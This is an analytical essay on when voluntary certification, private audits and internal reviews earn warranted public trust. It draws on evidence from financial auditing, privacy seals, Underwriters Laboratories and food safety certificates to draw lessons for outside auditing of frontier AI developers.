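# When voluntary certification earns public trust: lessons from financial auditing, product safety marks and food hygiene for frontier AI

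## Certification, private audit and internal review: what each promises

Certification, private audit and internal review are ways to check a firm's claims about its safety or honesty. In voluntary certification, a firm chooses to have an outside body test it or its product against a stated standard, and receives a public mark or certificate if it passes. In a private audit, an outside professional hired by the firm or its customer examines the firm and gives an opinion, which may or may not be made public. In an unpublished internal review, the firm's own staff check its claims, or peers do so in confidence, and the public never sees the findings. All three are common in accounting, consumer products and food, and some researchers now want outside auditors for the companies that build the most capable AI.

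### What the buyer cannot see

Diners cannot see salmonella in a restaurant kitchen, shoppers cannot see bad insulation inside a kettle, and shareholders cannot see whether a balance sheet is accurate. Economists sort such qualities by when, if ever, the buyer finds out about them. *Food Credence Attributes* (Schrobback, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the usual scheme to food. Colour and price are search attributes, because buyers can check them before they pay. Taste is an experience attribute, because buyers learn it by eating. Whether a carrot is organic or a chicken is safe is a credence attribute, because buyers cannot tell by looking or eating and need further, often costly, information. Phillip Nelson classified goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence type in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*.

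Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a narrower definition, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. Their main example is car repair. A driver whose car runs again with a new engine cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. If the driver pays only if the car works but cannot watch the repair, the mechanic can profit by doing a cheap repair and billing for an expensive one. If the driver also asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for imaginary work, but may be tempted to replace parts that were fine. A certificate that covers only part of what a buyer cares about can likewise shift cheating to the parts it doesn't cover.

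People who get food poisoning often cannot tell which meal caused it. Lim, Zheng and Ollinger (2026), in *Signaling Food Safety*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), note that investigators also find it hard to trace an illness to its source, and that shops and caterers may therefore carry a disproportionate share of the cost of an incident. This helps to explain why retailers, more than diners, have pushed for food safety certificates. Dangerous kettles and fraudulent accounts often do come to light, but too late for the people who relied on them. Even late discovery matters, because the market can drop a bad certifier only if somebody eventually discovers its mistake.

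### Who checks, against what, who sees it, and what follows

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the field's terms, classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from whoever makes or provides the thing being checked. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. The standard defines certification as a third-party statement that a product, firm or person has met specified requirements. It calls the same statement a "declaration" when a maker issues it about its own goods.

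A certifier is an outsider who works from requirements written in advance. The public sees only a brief summary of the result, often a symbol on a box. A firm that fails gets no mark, but a shopper who sees no mark usually cannot tell whether the product failed or the maker never applied. Certifiers repeat their checks to keep a certificate valid, and they can suspend it temporarily or withdraw it altogether. The assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", as ISO/IEC put it in a note to the definition.

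Private audits vary much more. The auditor may work from national accounting rules, a customer's own checklist, or whatever criteria the contract names. The client receives the opinion and may be free to keep it private. The consequences of a bad opinion depend on who reads it. A bank may refuse a loan, a supermarket may cancel an order, or the firm may simply get a list of things to fix. The word "audit" causes confusion because it also describes a method, the systematic gathering and weighing of evidence against requirements, which certifiers use too. The poultry certificates that Lim and colleagues studied all rest on audits, but they are certificates because a passing plant receives a standard credential that any buyer can recognise.

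In an internal review, the firm can choose the standard, keep the findings to itself and decide what happens next. This lets staff be blunt in a way outsiders rarely can, but it gives the public no evidence by which to judge the firm. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a check by an outside consultant who acts for the firm and under its control still counts as internal, or "first-party". The definitions are based on control and do not mention payment. They also leave open whether an auditor whom the client can replace next year is really free of the client's control.

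| | Voluntary certification | Private audit | Unpublished internal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial auditing** | A charity displays a watchdog's seal after a check of its finances | An accounting firm gives a bank its opinion on a family company's books | A company's internal auditors report to its board on how staff approve payments |
| **Product safety** | A laboratory tests a kettle and lets the maker print its mark | A retailer hires an inspector to visit the kettle factory before ordering | The maker's engineers test kettles from the production line |
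| **Food hygiene** | A poultry plant earns a certificate under the Safe Quality Food programme | A burger chain sends an auditor to the plant that makes its patties | A restaurant manager goes through the kitchen's fridge temperature log |

Certifiers and testing laboratories also need to be checked. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that one of them is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. For example, a kettle is certified, while the laboratory that tested it is accredited. Everyday speech blurs this distinction, and many businesses described as "accredited" are only certified. An accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the scheme, so the word "accredited" alone does not show how strong that authority is. *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the International Accreditation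 Forum, now carries a notice that the forum ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Adding another layer of checkers has limits. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in a text on the University of Cambridge website, sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, since every guarantee rests at some point on trust.

### Degrees of "voluntary"

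A firm may have itself checked because the law requires it, because a buyer or an insurer insists, or because it chooses to. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a post from a UK government unit for data and AI ethics, lists aerospace, nuclear safety, food safety and medical devices among the fields where regulation creates the need for certification. In other fields, firms seek certificates to stand out from competitors. The same kind of check can be done for any of these reasons. For example, many countries require listed companies to have their accounts audited, a bank may make an audit a condition of a loan to a small company, and another small company may choose to have one without being asked.

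Much voluntary certification is in practice a customer requirement. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*, buyers of raw ground meat for some fast food restaurants have had detailed safety standards since the early 2000s, and schools, nursing homes and hospitals may ask more of their suppliers because they feed vulnerable people. The Global Food Safety Initiative, which a coalition of large retailers and manufacturers founded in May 2000, publishes benchmarks that certification programmes must meet, but does not certify anyone itself. A certificate from one of those programmes has become a condition of selling into high-value food markets. Lim and colleagues found that more than half of US poultry plants held one in 2023–24. A plant can decline certification, but it then gives up the customers who require it.

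A firm's decision to seek certification may be evidence about the firm if it could easily have gone without. When every serious supplier has to hold the certificate, any evidence has to come from the test itself.

Most restaurant grades come from government inspectors, who visit whether or not the owner agrees, so the grades are not voluntary certification. They are still useful evidence here because a diner reading a grade card has the same problem as a shopper reading a safety mark on a kettle. And because inspectors visit every restaurant, researchers can study the effects of publishing grades without worrying that only the cleaner restaurants signed up. USDA uses its own inspectors too, and in 2008 it began to disclose online which of three performance categories each chicken-carcass plant fell into on Salmonella tests. Lim and colleagues report that overall Salmonella rates then fell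 sharply, with negligible effect on the worst performers. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Evidence from compulsory inspection also cannot show who would have volunteered, or how a checker behaves when the firm being checked pays for the work.

### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude. A shopper who buys a safety-marked kettle without testing it relies on the mark, even if she says she doesn't trust it. Reliance is public when many people act this way on a certificate or an audit opinion. Reliance on a certificate is warranted when the certificate separates sound firms from unsound ones.

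*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines warranted trust causally, as trust that would change if the system's trustworthiness changed. By this definition, buyers are warranted in relying on a poultry plant's hygiene certificate if the plant would lose the certificate, and their business with it, when its hygiene slipped. If the plant would keep the certificate regardless, their trust is unwarranted even in a year when the plant happens to be clean.

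The poultry report comes close to a direct test. Lim and colleagues matched the certification records of 592 US plants to government laboratory results from October 2023 to March 2024, with 13,837 tests for Salmonella and 7,519 for Campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning. Products from certified plants were less likely to test positive for Salmonella, but only one of the three certification programmes was linked to lower rates of Campylobacter. The study cannot show that certification made any plant cleaner, since cleaner plants may be the ones that apply. That hardly matters to a buyer choosing a supplier, who only needs the certificate to identify the cleaner plants. On this evidence, a buyer has some reason to treat the certificates as a sign of less Salmonella, but only one programme's certificate as a sign of less Campylobacter.

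People can misplace both trust and distrust. O'Neill's example of misplaced trust in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a keynote at a symposium at Gresham College (2009), is Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly canny professionals and ordinary savers handed billions. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, add that he got away with his fraud for almost two decades, and that more trust would have helped nobody. Guatemalan raspberry growers suffered from the opposite error. In 1996 a parasite outbreak made 1,465 people ill in the United States and Canada, and US authorities named the growers' berries as the likely source. The USDA Economic Research Service later recorded that the growers had solved the problem but that demand had recovered to only about a third of its earlier level.

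A survey of trust cannot by itself show that a scheme works. FoodNavigator-USA's *Third party food safety certification vital for consumers* (2010) reported research in which shoppers gave evidence of third-party certification more weight than brand name, proof of traceability or government inspection. They could have given the same answers if the certificates had been worthless. O'Neill objects that such polls record attitudes to whole classes of people or institutions, and that these attitudes need not rest on evidence. She cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of Britons trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, which does not help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor.

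Low trust proves just as little about whether checks work. O'Neill points out that public trust fell in the same decades that governments and professions were adding audits and targets. The checks may have failed to make institutions more trustworthy, or they may have done some good but produced reports that no outsider could use. Polls cannot show which. Research on trust labels for AI products has the same limit. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which labels raised users' trust and another that found no evidence of a rise. Even if both had found a rise, we would not know whether the extra trust went to the systems that deserved it. Surveys can show whether people notice a mark and what they think it means, but finding out whether they are right to rely on it requires comparing the firms that passed with the firms that did not.

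### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Buyers find it especially hard to judge the safety of these systems because much of the relevant information is confidential, sometimes for good reasons, and takes expertise to interpret. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing the systems. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and they propose private auditors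 with deep access to confidential information. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or certify products, so they have a stake in the answer. It is still fair to compare AI with these older industries, which have long enough records to test the comparison.

Five conditions probably determine whether the public keeps relying on a check and whether it should. First, sound firms must find it easier to volunteer than unsound ones, so that volunteering is informative. Second, the standard must be testable, so that two competent checkers who look at the same kitchen reach much the same verdict. Third, the checker must be independent of the firm that pays. Fourth, results, including bad ones, must be published where the people who would act on them will see them. Fifth, firms that cheat and checkers that miss the cheating must both face consequences.

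## Why firms volunteer to be checked and what volunteering shows

A firm that volunteers for a check pays a fee, lets inspectors examine its kitchen or its books, and risks failing. It volunteers because it expects customers, lenders or insurers to treat it better afterwards. Outsiders can learn from that decision as well as from the result, if a bad firm would have decided differently. Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 using education as an example. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the courses taught her nothing useful, as long as less able people would have found it too much trouble to get.

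### When a mark separates sound firms from unsound ones

Suppose half the firms in a market are sound, half are unsound, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A check costs 2, and a firm that passes earns an extra 10 from customers who trust the mark. Sound firms always pass, so they apply and gain 8. An unsound firm with a 10% chance of passing expects to earn 1, less than the check costs, so it does not apply. Every marked firm is then sound, even though the check is imperfect, because only sound firms apply.

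If unsound firms pass half the time, they expect to earn 5, so they apply. Out of 100 sound firms and 100 unsound ones, 150 now get the mark, and only 100 of those, or two thirds, are sound.

| Chance that an unsound firm passes | What it expects to earn from applying | Does it pay 2 to apply? | Share of marked firms that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | No | 100% |
| 30% | 3 | Yes | 77% |
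| 50% | 5 | Yes | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | Yes | 53% |

Applying becomes worthwhile for an unsound firm when its chance of passing exceeds 20%, which is the cost of the check divided by the value of the mark. A mark therefore becomes harder to protect as it becomes more valuable. If customers came to pay 30 extra for it, even a 10% chance of passing would be worth 3, more than the check costs, and unsound firms would apply to a scheme that used to deter them.

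Buyers' scepticism doesn't necessarily stop unsound firms from applying. Suppose buyers would pay up to 10 more to deal with a firm they know is sound than with one they know is unsound. Once they realise that only two thirds of marked firms are sound, they will pay about 6.7 extra for the mark. An unsound firm with even odds of passing can then expect 3.3 from applying, which is more than the certifier's price of 2, so it still applies. Sound firms lose most from the buyers' doubts, since their gain after paying the certifier falls from 8 to 4.7. The certifier could deter unsound firms by raising its price to somewhere between 5 and 10 while buyers still trust the mark, but this would also put off sound firms that are small or short of cash. It could also publish the names of firms that fail. If buyers still trusted the mark and the price stayed at 2, an unsound firm with even odds of passing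 would stay away if a public failure cost it more than 6.

In all these cases the mark still helps buyers, because a two-thirds chance of choosing a sound firm is better than an even chance. A mark becomes misleading only if sound firms don't apply. Suppose only 20 of the 100 sound firms apply, because the others have well-known names and the mark would add little to their sales. All 100 unsound firms apply and 50 pass. Then 29% of marked firms are sound, compared with 62% of unmarked ones, so a buyer would do better to choose an unmarked firm.

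Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Write *t* for "the firm is trustworthy" and *s* for "the firm has the seal". Then

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)]

The seal should raise a buyer's confidence in a firm only if trustworthy firms hold it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. For each group, that rate is the share of firms that apply multiplied by the share of applicants that pass. A lax check therefore weakens the seal in two ways, because it passes more of the untrustworthy firms that apply and encourages more of them to apply.

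### American audits before the law required them

American companies in the early twentieth century provide the best evidence that firms will pay for serious checks without a government order. Federal law did not regulate most company audits until the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The second act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which within months required audited annual reports from companies on the stock exchanges. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) searched scanned annual reports from 1,528 public companies up to 1940 for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of the companies had an auditor in 1900, and about 80% did in 1933. After allowing for this long upward trend, the paper estimates that the 1934 mandate raised the audit rate by at most 8 percentage points.

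From April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange asked companies that wanted a listing to commit to annual audits, so the last part of the rise was not purely voluntary. Most of the rise came earlier, however. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2013) cites Chow's count of 165 American companies in 1926. In that count, 79% of companies on the New York exchange already had audits, as did 48% of those whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning directly between dealers. The audited companies were larger, owed more relative to their size, and had more loan agreements with conditions based on their accounts.

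Companies also seem to have chosen their auditors with some care. Bourveau and colleagues compared the auditor each company hired with the others it could have hired. Companies favoured auditors that had many clients and did not depend heavily on any one of them, and auditors that had offices nearby and knew their industry. An auditor with many clients can withstand losing one, and would lose a lot of business if a scandal drove away the rest. The apparent preference for large auditors may partly reflect how concentrated the market was, because ten firms did 68% of the audits and the average company would appear to favour them whatever its reasons. The preference for auditors that did not depend on any one client is harder to explain this way. If anything, these qualities mattered less to companies after 1934 than before.

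Audit statements did change around 1934, becoming about 50% longer and much more alike. Auditors also moved from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting principles, which is a smaller promise. These changes had begun before the SEC existed, and the statements of over-the-counter companies, which the mandate did not cover, changed in much the same way. In the journal version of their paper, *Public company auditing around the securities exchange act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2025) conclude that early regulation seems to have done little more than codify what auditors already did. They also apply this history to today's checks on environmental and social reporting.

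Companies that the mandate forced to start audits gained no significant advantage in market value, or in how easily investors could trade their shares, over companies that had already volunteered. Forced audits may have been worth little, or the mandate may have increased confidence in the whole market and helped both groups equally. Bourveau and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely, partly because over-the-counter shares followed similar trends.

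A company's refusal to be audited is easy to misread. The companies that never had audits were, on average, larger and more profitable than the volunteers and paid dividends more often. They probably had less need to raise money from strangers, and so less reason to pay an auditor. But Kreuger & Toll, a famous conglomerate that resisted audits, ran a pyramid scheme and went bankrupt in 1932. An investor in 1930 who knew only that a company had no auditor could not have told whether it was rich enough not to need one or was hiding fraud.

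This history shows that investors valued audits and that companies noticed. It is weaker evidence that the audits were accurate, because nobody has counted how many false accounts those auditors caught or missed.

### British companies that could stop

Britain, by contrast, relaxed its audit requirement. From 30 January 2004, a private company could drop its audit if it met two of three limits: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million, and no more than 50 employees. It still had to file public accounts, so researchers could follow companies that kept their auditors and those that did not.

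Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used the change to separate the effect of being checked from the effect of showing that the company is willing to be checked, which a voluntary audit normally combines. Of the 5,139 small companies in the sample, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit in 2004 and 1,699 (33%) dropped it straight away, according to ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article by Lennox. The companies that kept it were audited in both 2003 and 2004, so the amount of checking stayed the same, but outsiders could now see that these companies wanted it. Their credit ratings improved, even after controls for the wider economy and for changes in each company's size and performance. The ratings of the companies that dropped the audit fell significantly.

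The rise is better evidence of signalling than the fall. A company that dropped its audit lost the checking and sent a bad signal at the same time, so its lower rating reflects both. But even the rise is evidence of signalling only if an audit in 2004 gave lenders as much assurance as one in 2003. In 2003, when audits were still compulsory, the companies that would later drop them paid their auditors £4,270 on average, while those that would keep them paid £5,680. The gap remained after controls for company size and type of auditor. Lennox interprets this to mean that the companies that later dropped their audits had been buying as little audit as the law allowed.

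A good argument for leaving checks voluntary is that when the law requires every company to have an audit, a lender cannot tell the companies that welcome it from those that put up with it. The usual counterargument is that audits also help lenders and future shareholders who do not pay for them, so companies left to themselves will buy too few. Lennox accepts this in general, but thinks it matters little for a small private company if few outsiders use its accounts.

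However, a credit rating is an opinion, so better ratings show that raters relied on the audit but don't show whether that reliance was warranted. Rating agencies had also expressed reservations about the audit exemption, and may simply have disliked unaudited accounts. *The impact of voluntary audit on credit ratings* (Dedman and Kausar, 2012) comes closer to testing whether the raters were right. It also found higher credit scores among companies that kept the audit, even though those companies reported lower average profits. Companies that opted out reported less conservatively, which roughly means that they were slower to recognise bad news or quicker to count good news. Some of their extra profit may therefore have come from generous bookkeeping. It is unclear whether dropping the audit made companies less careful or less careful companies chose to drop it, but a lender has reason to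 be wary in both cases.

Companies kept their auditors for reasons besides honesty. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox followed 6,274 newly exempt companies, typically with sales of about £2 million and fewer than four shareholders. Companies were more likely to keep the audit if they were larger, had subsidiaries, had more shareholders and directors, or had bought other services from their auditor. Those about to raise money were also more likely to keep it. The company issued new shares the following year in 15.4% of the audited observations, compared with 11.2% of the unaudited ones. So a voluntary audit may show that a company has nothing to hide, but it may also show that the owners don't run the business day to day, or that its auditor also prepares its tax return.

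The share of companies that kept the audit fell from 71% in 2004 to 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006. Dedman and colleagues suggest that some companies learned late that they could stop, while others first had to renegotiate loan agreements that required audited accounts. If so, many of the companies that kept the audit in 2004 had not done so by choice, and keeping it was a weaker signal to lenders that year than it appeared.

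### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Around the same time, American websites were displaying seals to assure visitors that their privacy practices were good. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, whose members included Microsoft and eBay. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman compared the membership list with test results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that address received. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy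 sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so it failed the Bayes condition by a wide margin.

TRUSTe's certified members in January 2006 included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software got onto people's computers without their consent and reinstalled itself disguised as a printer driver. Another member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe investigated a third company, Gratis Internet, after complaints in 2004 and cleared it. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

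One reasonable objection to the comparison is that sites that ask visitors to sign up or download something can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple sites can, and may be more likely to want a seal. Edelman repeated the analysis on those sites alone, and the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, though less strongly. A harder one is that TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or ban bundled spyware, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems fair when judging whether visitors were right to rely on the seal, but less fair when judging whether TRUSTe did the job it had described. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

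TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings and defended its process as rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Edelman (2006) accepted that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had since lost their seals.

The 12% failure rate allows a rough estimate of the share of untrustworthy applicants that passed. If it applied to the study's 924 certified sites, about 1,050 had applied and 126 had failed. Even if all 126 were untrustworthy, 50 of the 176 untrustworthy applicants (28%) passed. If trustworthy and untrustworthy sites failed at the same rate, 88% of the untrustworthy ones passed. The true share could be anywhere in that range, or higher. For certified sites to be as trustworthy as uncertified ones, TRUSTe would have had to reject 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites it certified.

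Dishonest sites had plenty of reason to apply for a TRUSTe seal. The fee was at most $7,999 a year, probably little to a business that made its money from visitors' email addresses. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves and seldom withdrew a seal. It also earned a fee from each site it accepted, just as financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit.

Sites should stop paying for a worthless seal once visitors learn to ignore it, but Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so later members can benefit from the reputation of the first ones. TRUSTe's history fits this idea. Well-known companies founded it, partly to head off regulation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later tested as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of its January 2000 members and 3.4% of its January 2006 members. However, Edelman judged all of them by their recent behaviour,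 so we cannot tell from these figures which sites got better or worse over time.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between British audits and American privacy seals probably comes from how easily unsound firms could pass each check. A company that keeps its audit has to let a qualified outsider examine its records, while a website could get a TRUSTe seal largely by describing its own practices. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies measured how often dishonest companies get clean audits, but the two checks are unlikely to have been equally easy to pass.

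BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, a network of business-run complaint bodies, offered a privacy seal in the same market for a similar fee. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's data, about 1%, were untrustworthy, compared with the seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. The difference of four sites is in the expected direction, but it is small and not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result holds among complex sites, but his published table gives a negative estimate for them, also not significant. The comparison lends only weak support to the idea that stricter checks attract better firms.

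Whether a firm chooses a demanding check also depends on who reads the result. A rating agency looks at thousands of companies, keeps records, and loses business if it gets too many wrong, but someone buying a ringtone glances at a small green logo and may never connect it with the junk mail that arrives a month later. If readers cannot tell a good mark from a bad one, a firm gains as much from an easy check as from a hard one, so it will choose the easy one.

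### Who makes volunteering pay

Fire insurers had every reason to read safety marks carefully. Electric lighting was still new in the 1890s, bad wiring started fires, and insurers paid for the damage. They worried in particular about the World's Fair of 1893 in Chicago, a huge display of electric light in temporary buildings. William Henry Merrill, a young electrician from Boston, came to inspect the installations. The following year he opened a small testing laboratory with money from insurers, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. (An underwriter is an insurer who decides which risks to accept and at what price.)

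No law required manufacturers to send their wire or fire doors to Merrill. But insurers could charge more to cover a building full of untested equipment, or refuse to cover it, which gave builders and shopkeepers a reason to ask for tested goods. Insurers wanted to know which products would burn, so failed tests were useful to them too. In the terms of the worked example, they made the mark valuable to manufacturers but did not want bad products to pass. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidy, but insurers still bore the cost of a fire if the laboratory passed a dangerous product.

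Other groups then began to ask for the same mark. American cities wrote electrical and building codes into law, and local inspectors, who could not test every switch themselves, came to accept a laboratory's listing as evidence that equipment was safe to install. Federal workplace rules now require certain electrical equipment to be approved by one of several recognised laboratories, including UL. Large retailers often refuse to stock electrical goods without such a mark, since they may face lawsuits and recalls if a product catches fire. No general federal law requires a UL mark on a household kettle, but a manufacturer will find it hard to sell kettles through big American shops without a mark from UL or a competitor.

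Britain's Food Safety Act of 1990 gave a shop a defence against prosecution if it could prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions and shown "due diligence". Supermarkets that sold food under their own names therefore wanted evidence that they had checked the factories. At first many sent their own inspectors, and a factory with several customers might go through much the same inspection several times. In 1998 the British Retail Consortium, the shops' trade association, published a common standard so that one certificate could satisfy many buyers. The Global Food Safety Initiative later benchmarked certification programmes against one another's common requirements, so that buyers could accept certificates from several programmes.

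Insurers and supermarkets are better placed than the public to judge certificates. They buy often, can compare suppliers, have staff to ask what a certificate covers, and lose money when it is wrong. But their interests do not fully match the public's. A supermarket may care most about food poisoning that investigators can trace to its shelves, or about having paperwork to show in court, which a cheap certificate can provide. An insurer cares about fires it has to pay for and may care much less about a toaster that gives its owner a mild shock.

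### Voluntary in law, compulsory in practice

These histories give considerable support to a cynical conclusion, that "voluntary" schemes last only when firms have no real choice. Insurers and then building inspectors backed UL, and supermarkets backed the food certificates. The New York Stock Exchange demanded audits before the government did, and some British companies probably kept theirs in 2004 because a bank insisted. By contrast, no powerful buyer required BBBOnLine's privacy seal, which was a stricter scheme. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones. Edelman took the closure as a response to low take-up.

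But the claim goes too far. In 1926, six years before the New York exchange asked companies seeking a listing to commit to audits, most of the companies on it were already audited, as were nearly half of those traded over the counter. Two years after audits became optional, just over half of the British companies were still paying about £5,000 for one, so they probably hadn't just forgotten to cancel. Dedman and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere. In Canada, 73% of companies kept the audit in the first year of an exemption. Of 186 Australian private companies surveyed, 46% bought an external audit before the law required the larger ones to have one, and 79% of a sample of New Zealand societies bought some kind of audit. Lenders no doubt pressed some of these organisations to be audited, but probably not all of them.

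TRUSTe shows that a certification scheme can last without a demanding buyer. Websites bought its seal voluntarily, and hundreds renewed it year after year because they believed it brought in customers. A scheme can evidently survive for a long time if the people who trust it never find out that their trust was misplaced. A demanding buyer may still often be necessary for a strict scheme to last, because strict schemes cost more and lose applicants to easier ones.

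Who requires the certification also matters, because pressure from an insurer can keep a certifier careful in a way that a legal mandate alone may not. A legal duty stays in force until lawmakers change it, even if the checks have become a formality. An insurer that keeps paying for fires in buildings certified as safe has a financial reason to stop accepting the certificate, and can do so the next year. This works only if the insurer bears the loss and can trace it to the certificate. If the harm falls on someone else, or takes ten years to appear, the insurer may keep demanding certificates without caring whether they are any good.

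Pressure from buyers also removes the signal that Lennox and Pittman found. Lenders could learn something from a company's decision to keep its audit because a third of companies had dropped theirs. When a supermarket requires every supplier to have a certificate, it learns nothing from a supplier's decision to apply.

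## Standards that can be tested and marks that can be read

A certifier needs a testable standard to identify unsound firms and keep them out. Competent checkers must agree when they apply the standard (reliability), and their verdicts must predict the harm that buyers care about (predictive validity). Both take time to develop. CDEI interviewed experts in fields from cybersecurity to medical devices and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because standards and ways of testing against them had to come first.

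A test can be easy to repeat and still fail to measure the danger. In the early 1970s, American manufacturers sold foam plastics for buildings as "self-extinguishing" or "non-burning" based on small laboratory flame tests. Any laboratory could hold a burner to a strip of foam and time the flame, but foam that passed could burn fiercely when it lined the walls of a room. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case over these claims in 1973, and the industry settled the following year.

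Checkers can also disagree about individual cases even when their verdicts, taken over thousands of cases, pick out the more dangerous ones. This is good enough for a city deciding where to send its inspectors, but less useful to a diner, who has only one inspector's verdict to go on.

### Testing a kettle

A safety laboratory tests a kettle by trying to make it fail. Engineers apply a high voltage between the live parts and the casing to see whether the insulation holds, and measure how much current leaks. They run the kettle until its temperature settles, then let it boil dry or jam its thermostat, and watch for flames and exposed wires. The standard gives a limit for each measurement. If the samples pass, the maker may print the mark on every kettle it builds to the same design from the same parts. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced, usually several times a year, to compare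 the kettles on the line with the design on file, because a maker could otherwise submit a well-built sample and sell something cheaper.

Two laboratories testing the same kettle should mostly agree, because they compare measured voltages and temperatures with fixed limits. Engineers still have to judge where to put the temperature sensor and which faults to simulate. To find out which laboratories' results differ from the rest, they measure identical samples and compare results. Many also accept test reports from laboratories abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if their results often conflicted.

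It is harder to show that the tests predict fires. If marked kettles cause fewer fires than unmarked ones, that may be because careful manufacturers are more likely to apply, as with the poultry plants. A test also covers only the failures its writers thought of. When hoverboards became popular in 2015, no safety standard covered the whole machine, with its large lithium battery, motors and charger. Some sellers pointed to UL marks on a charger or another component, although UL had not certified any complete hoverboard. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states between December 2015 and mid-February 2016. UL published a standard for the whole machine in early 2016, after many of the fires had happened.

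### Auditing a set of accounts

An auditor first sets a materiality figure, the size above which a misstatement could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or £500,000 for a company that reports a profit of £10 million. The auditor then works out where an error of that size is most likely, looks at the company's controls, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and checks samples of transactions. If the errors found, plus an estimate of those in what was not checked, total less than the materiality figure, the auditor can give a clean opinion. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which international auditing standards define as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

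Sampling is one reason why it cannot be absolute. If a share *p* of a large batch of invoices is false and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of picking no false ones is

(1 − p)^n

If 5% of invoices are false, a random sample of 60 has only about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If 1% are false, that chance is 55%, and the auditor would need to sample 299 invoices for a 95% chance of including even one false one. If one in a thousand is false, the auditor would need 2,995. Auditors improve these odds by picking out large and unusual items, but they also have to recognise a false invoice when they see it.

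Two firms rarely audit the same accounts separately, so nobody has a good direct measure of how often auditors agree. The closest substitute is regulators' reviews of auditors' files. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. The board deliberately picks risky audits, and an opinion based on too little evidence can still be correct. Even so, trained accountants looking at the same work often disagreed about whether it was enough.

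Auditors predict bankruptcy somewhat better than chance, although that is not quite their job. They must warn readers when they seriously doubt that a company can keep going for the next year or so. In their research review, *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*, Carson, Fargher and colleagues (2013) found that 40% to 50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no such warning in their last audit report. Of all the companies that did receive a warning, 80% to 90% survived the following year. Warned companies still failed far more often than ordinary companies, so a lender should take a warning seriously but not be much reassured by its absence.

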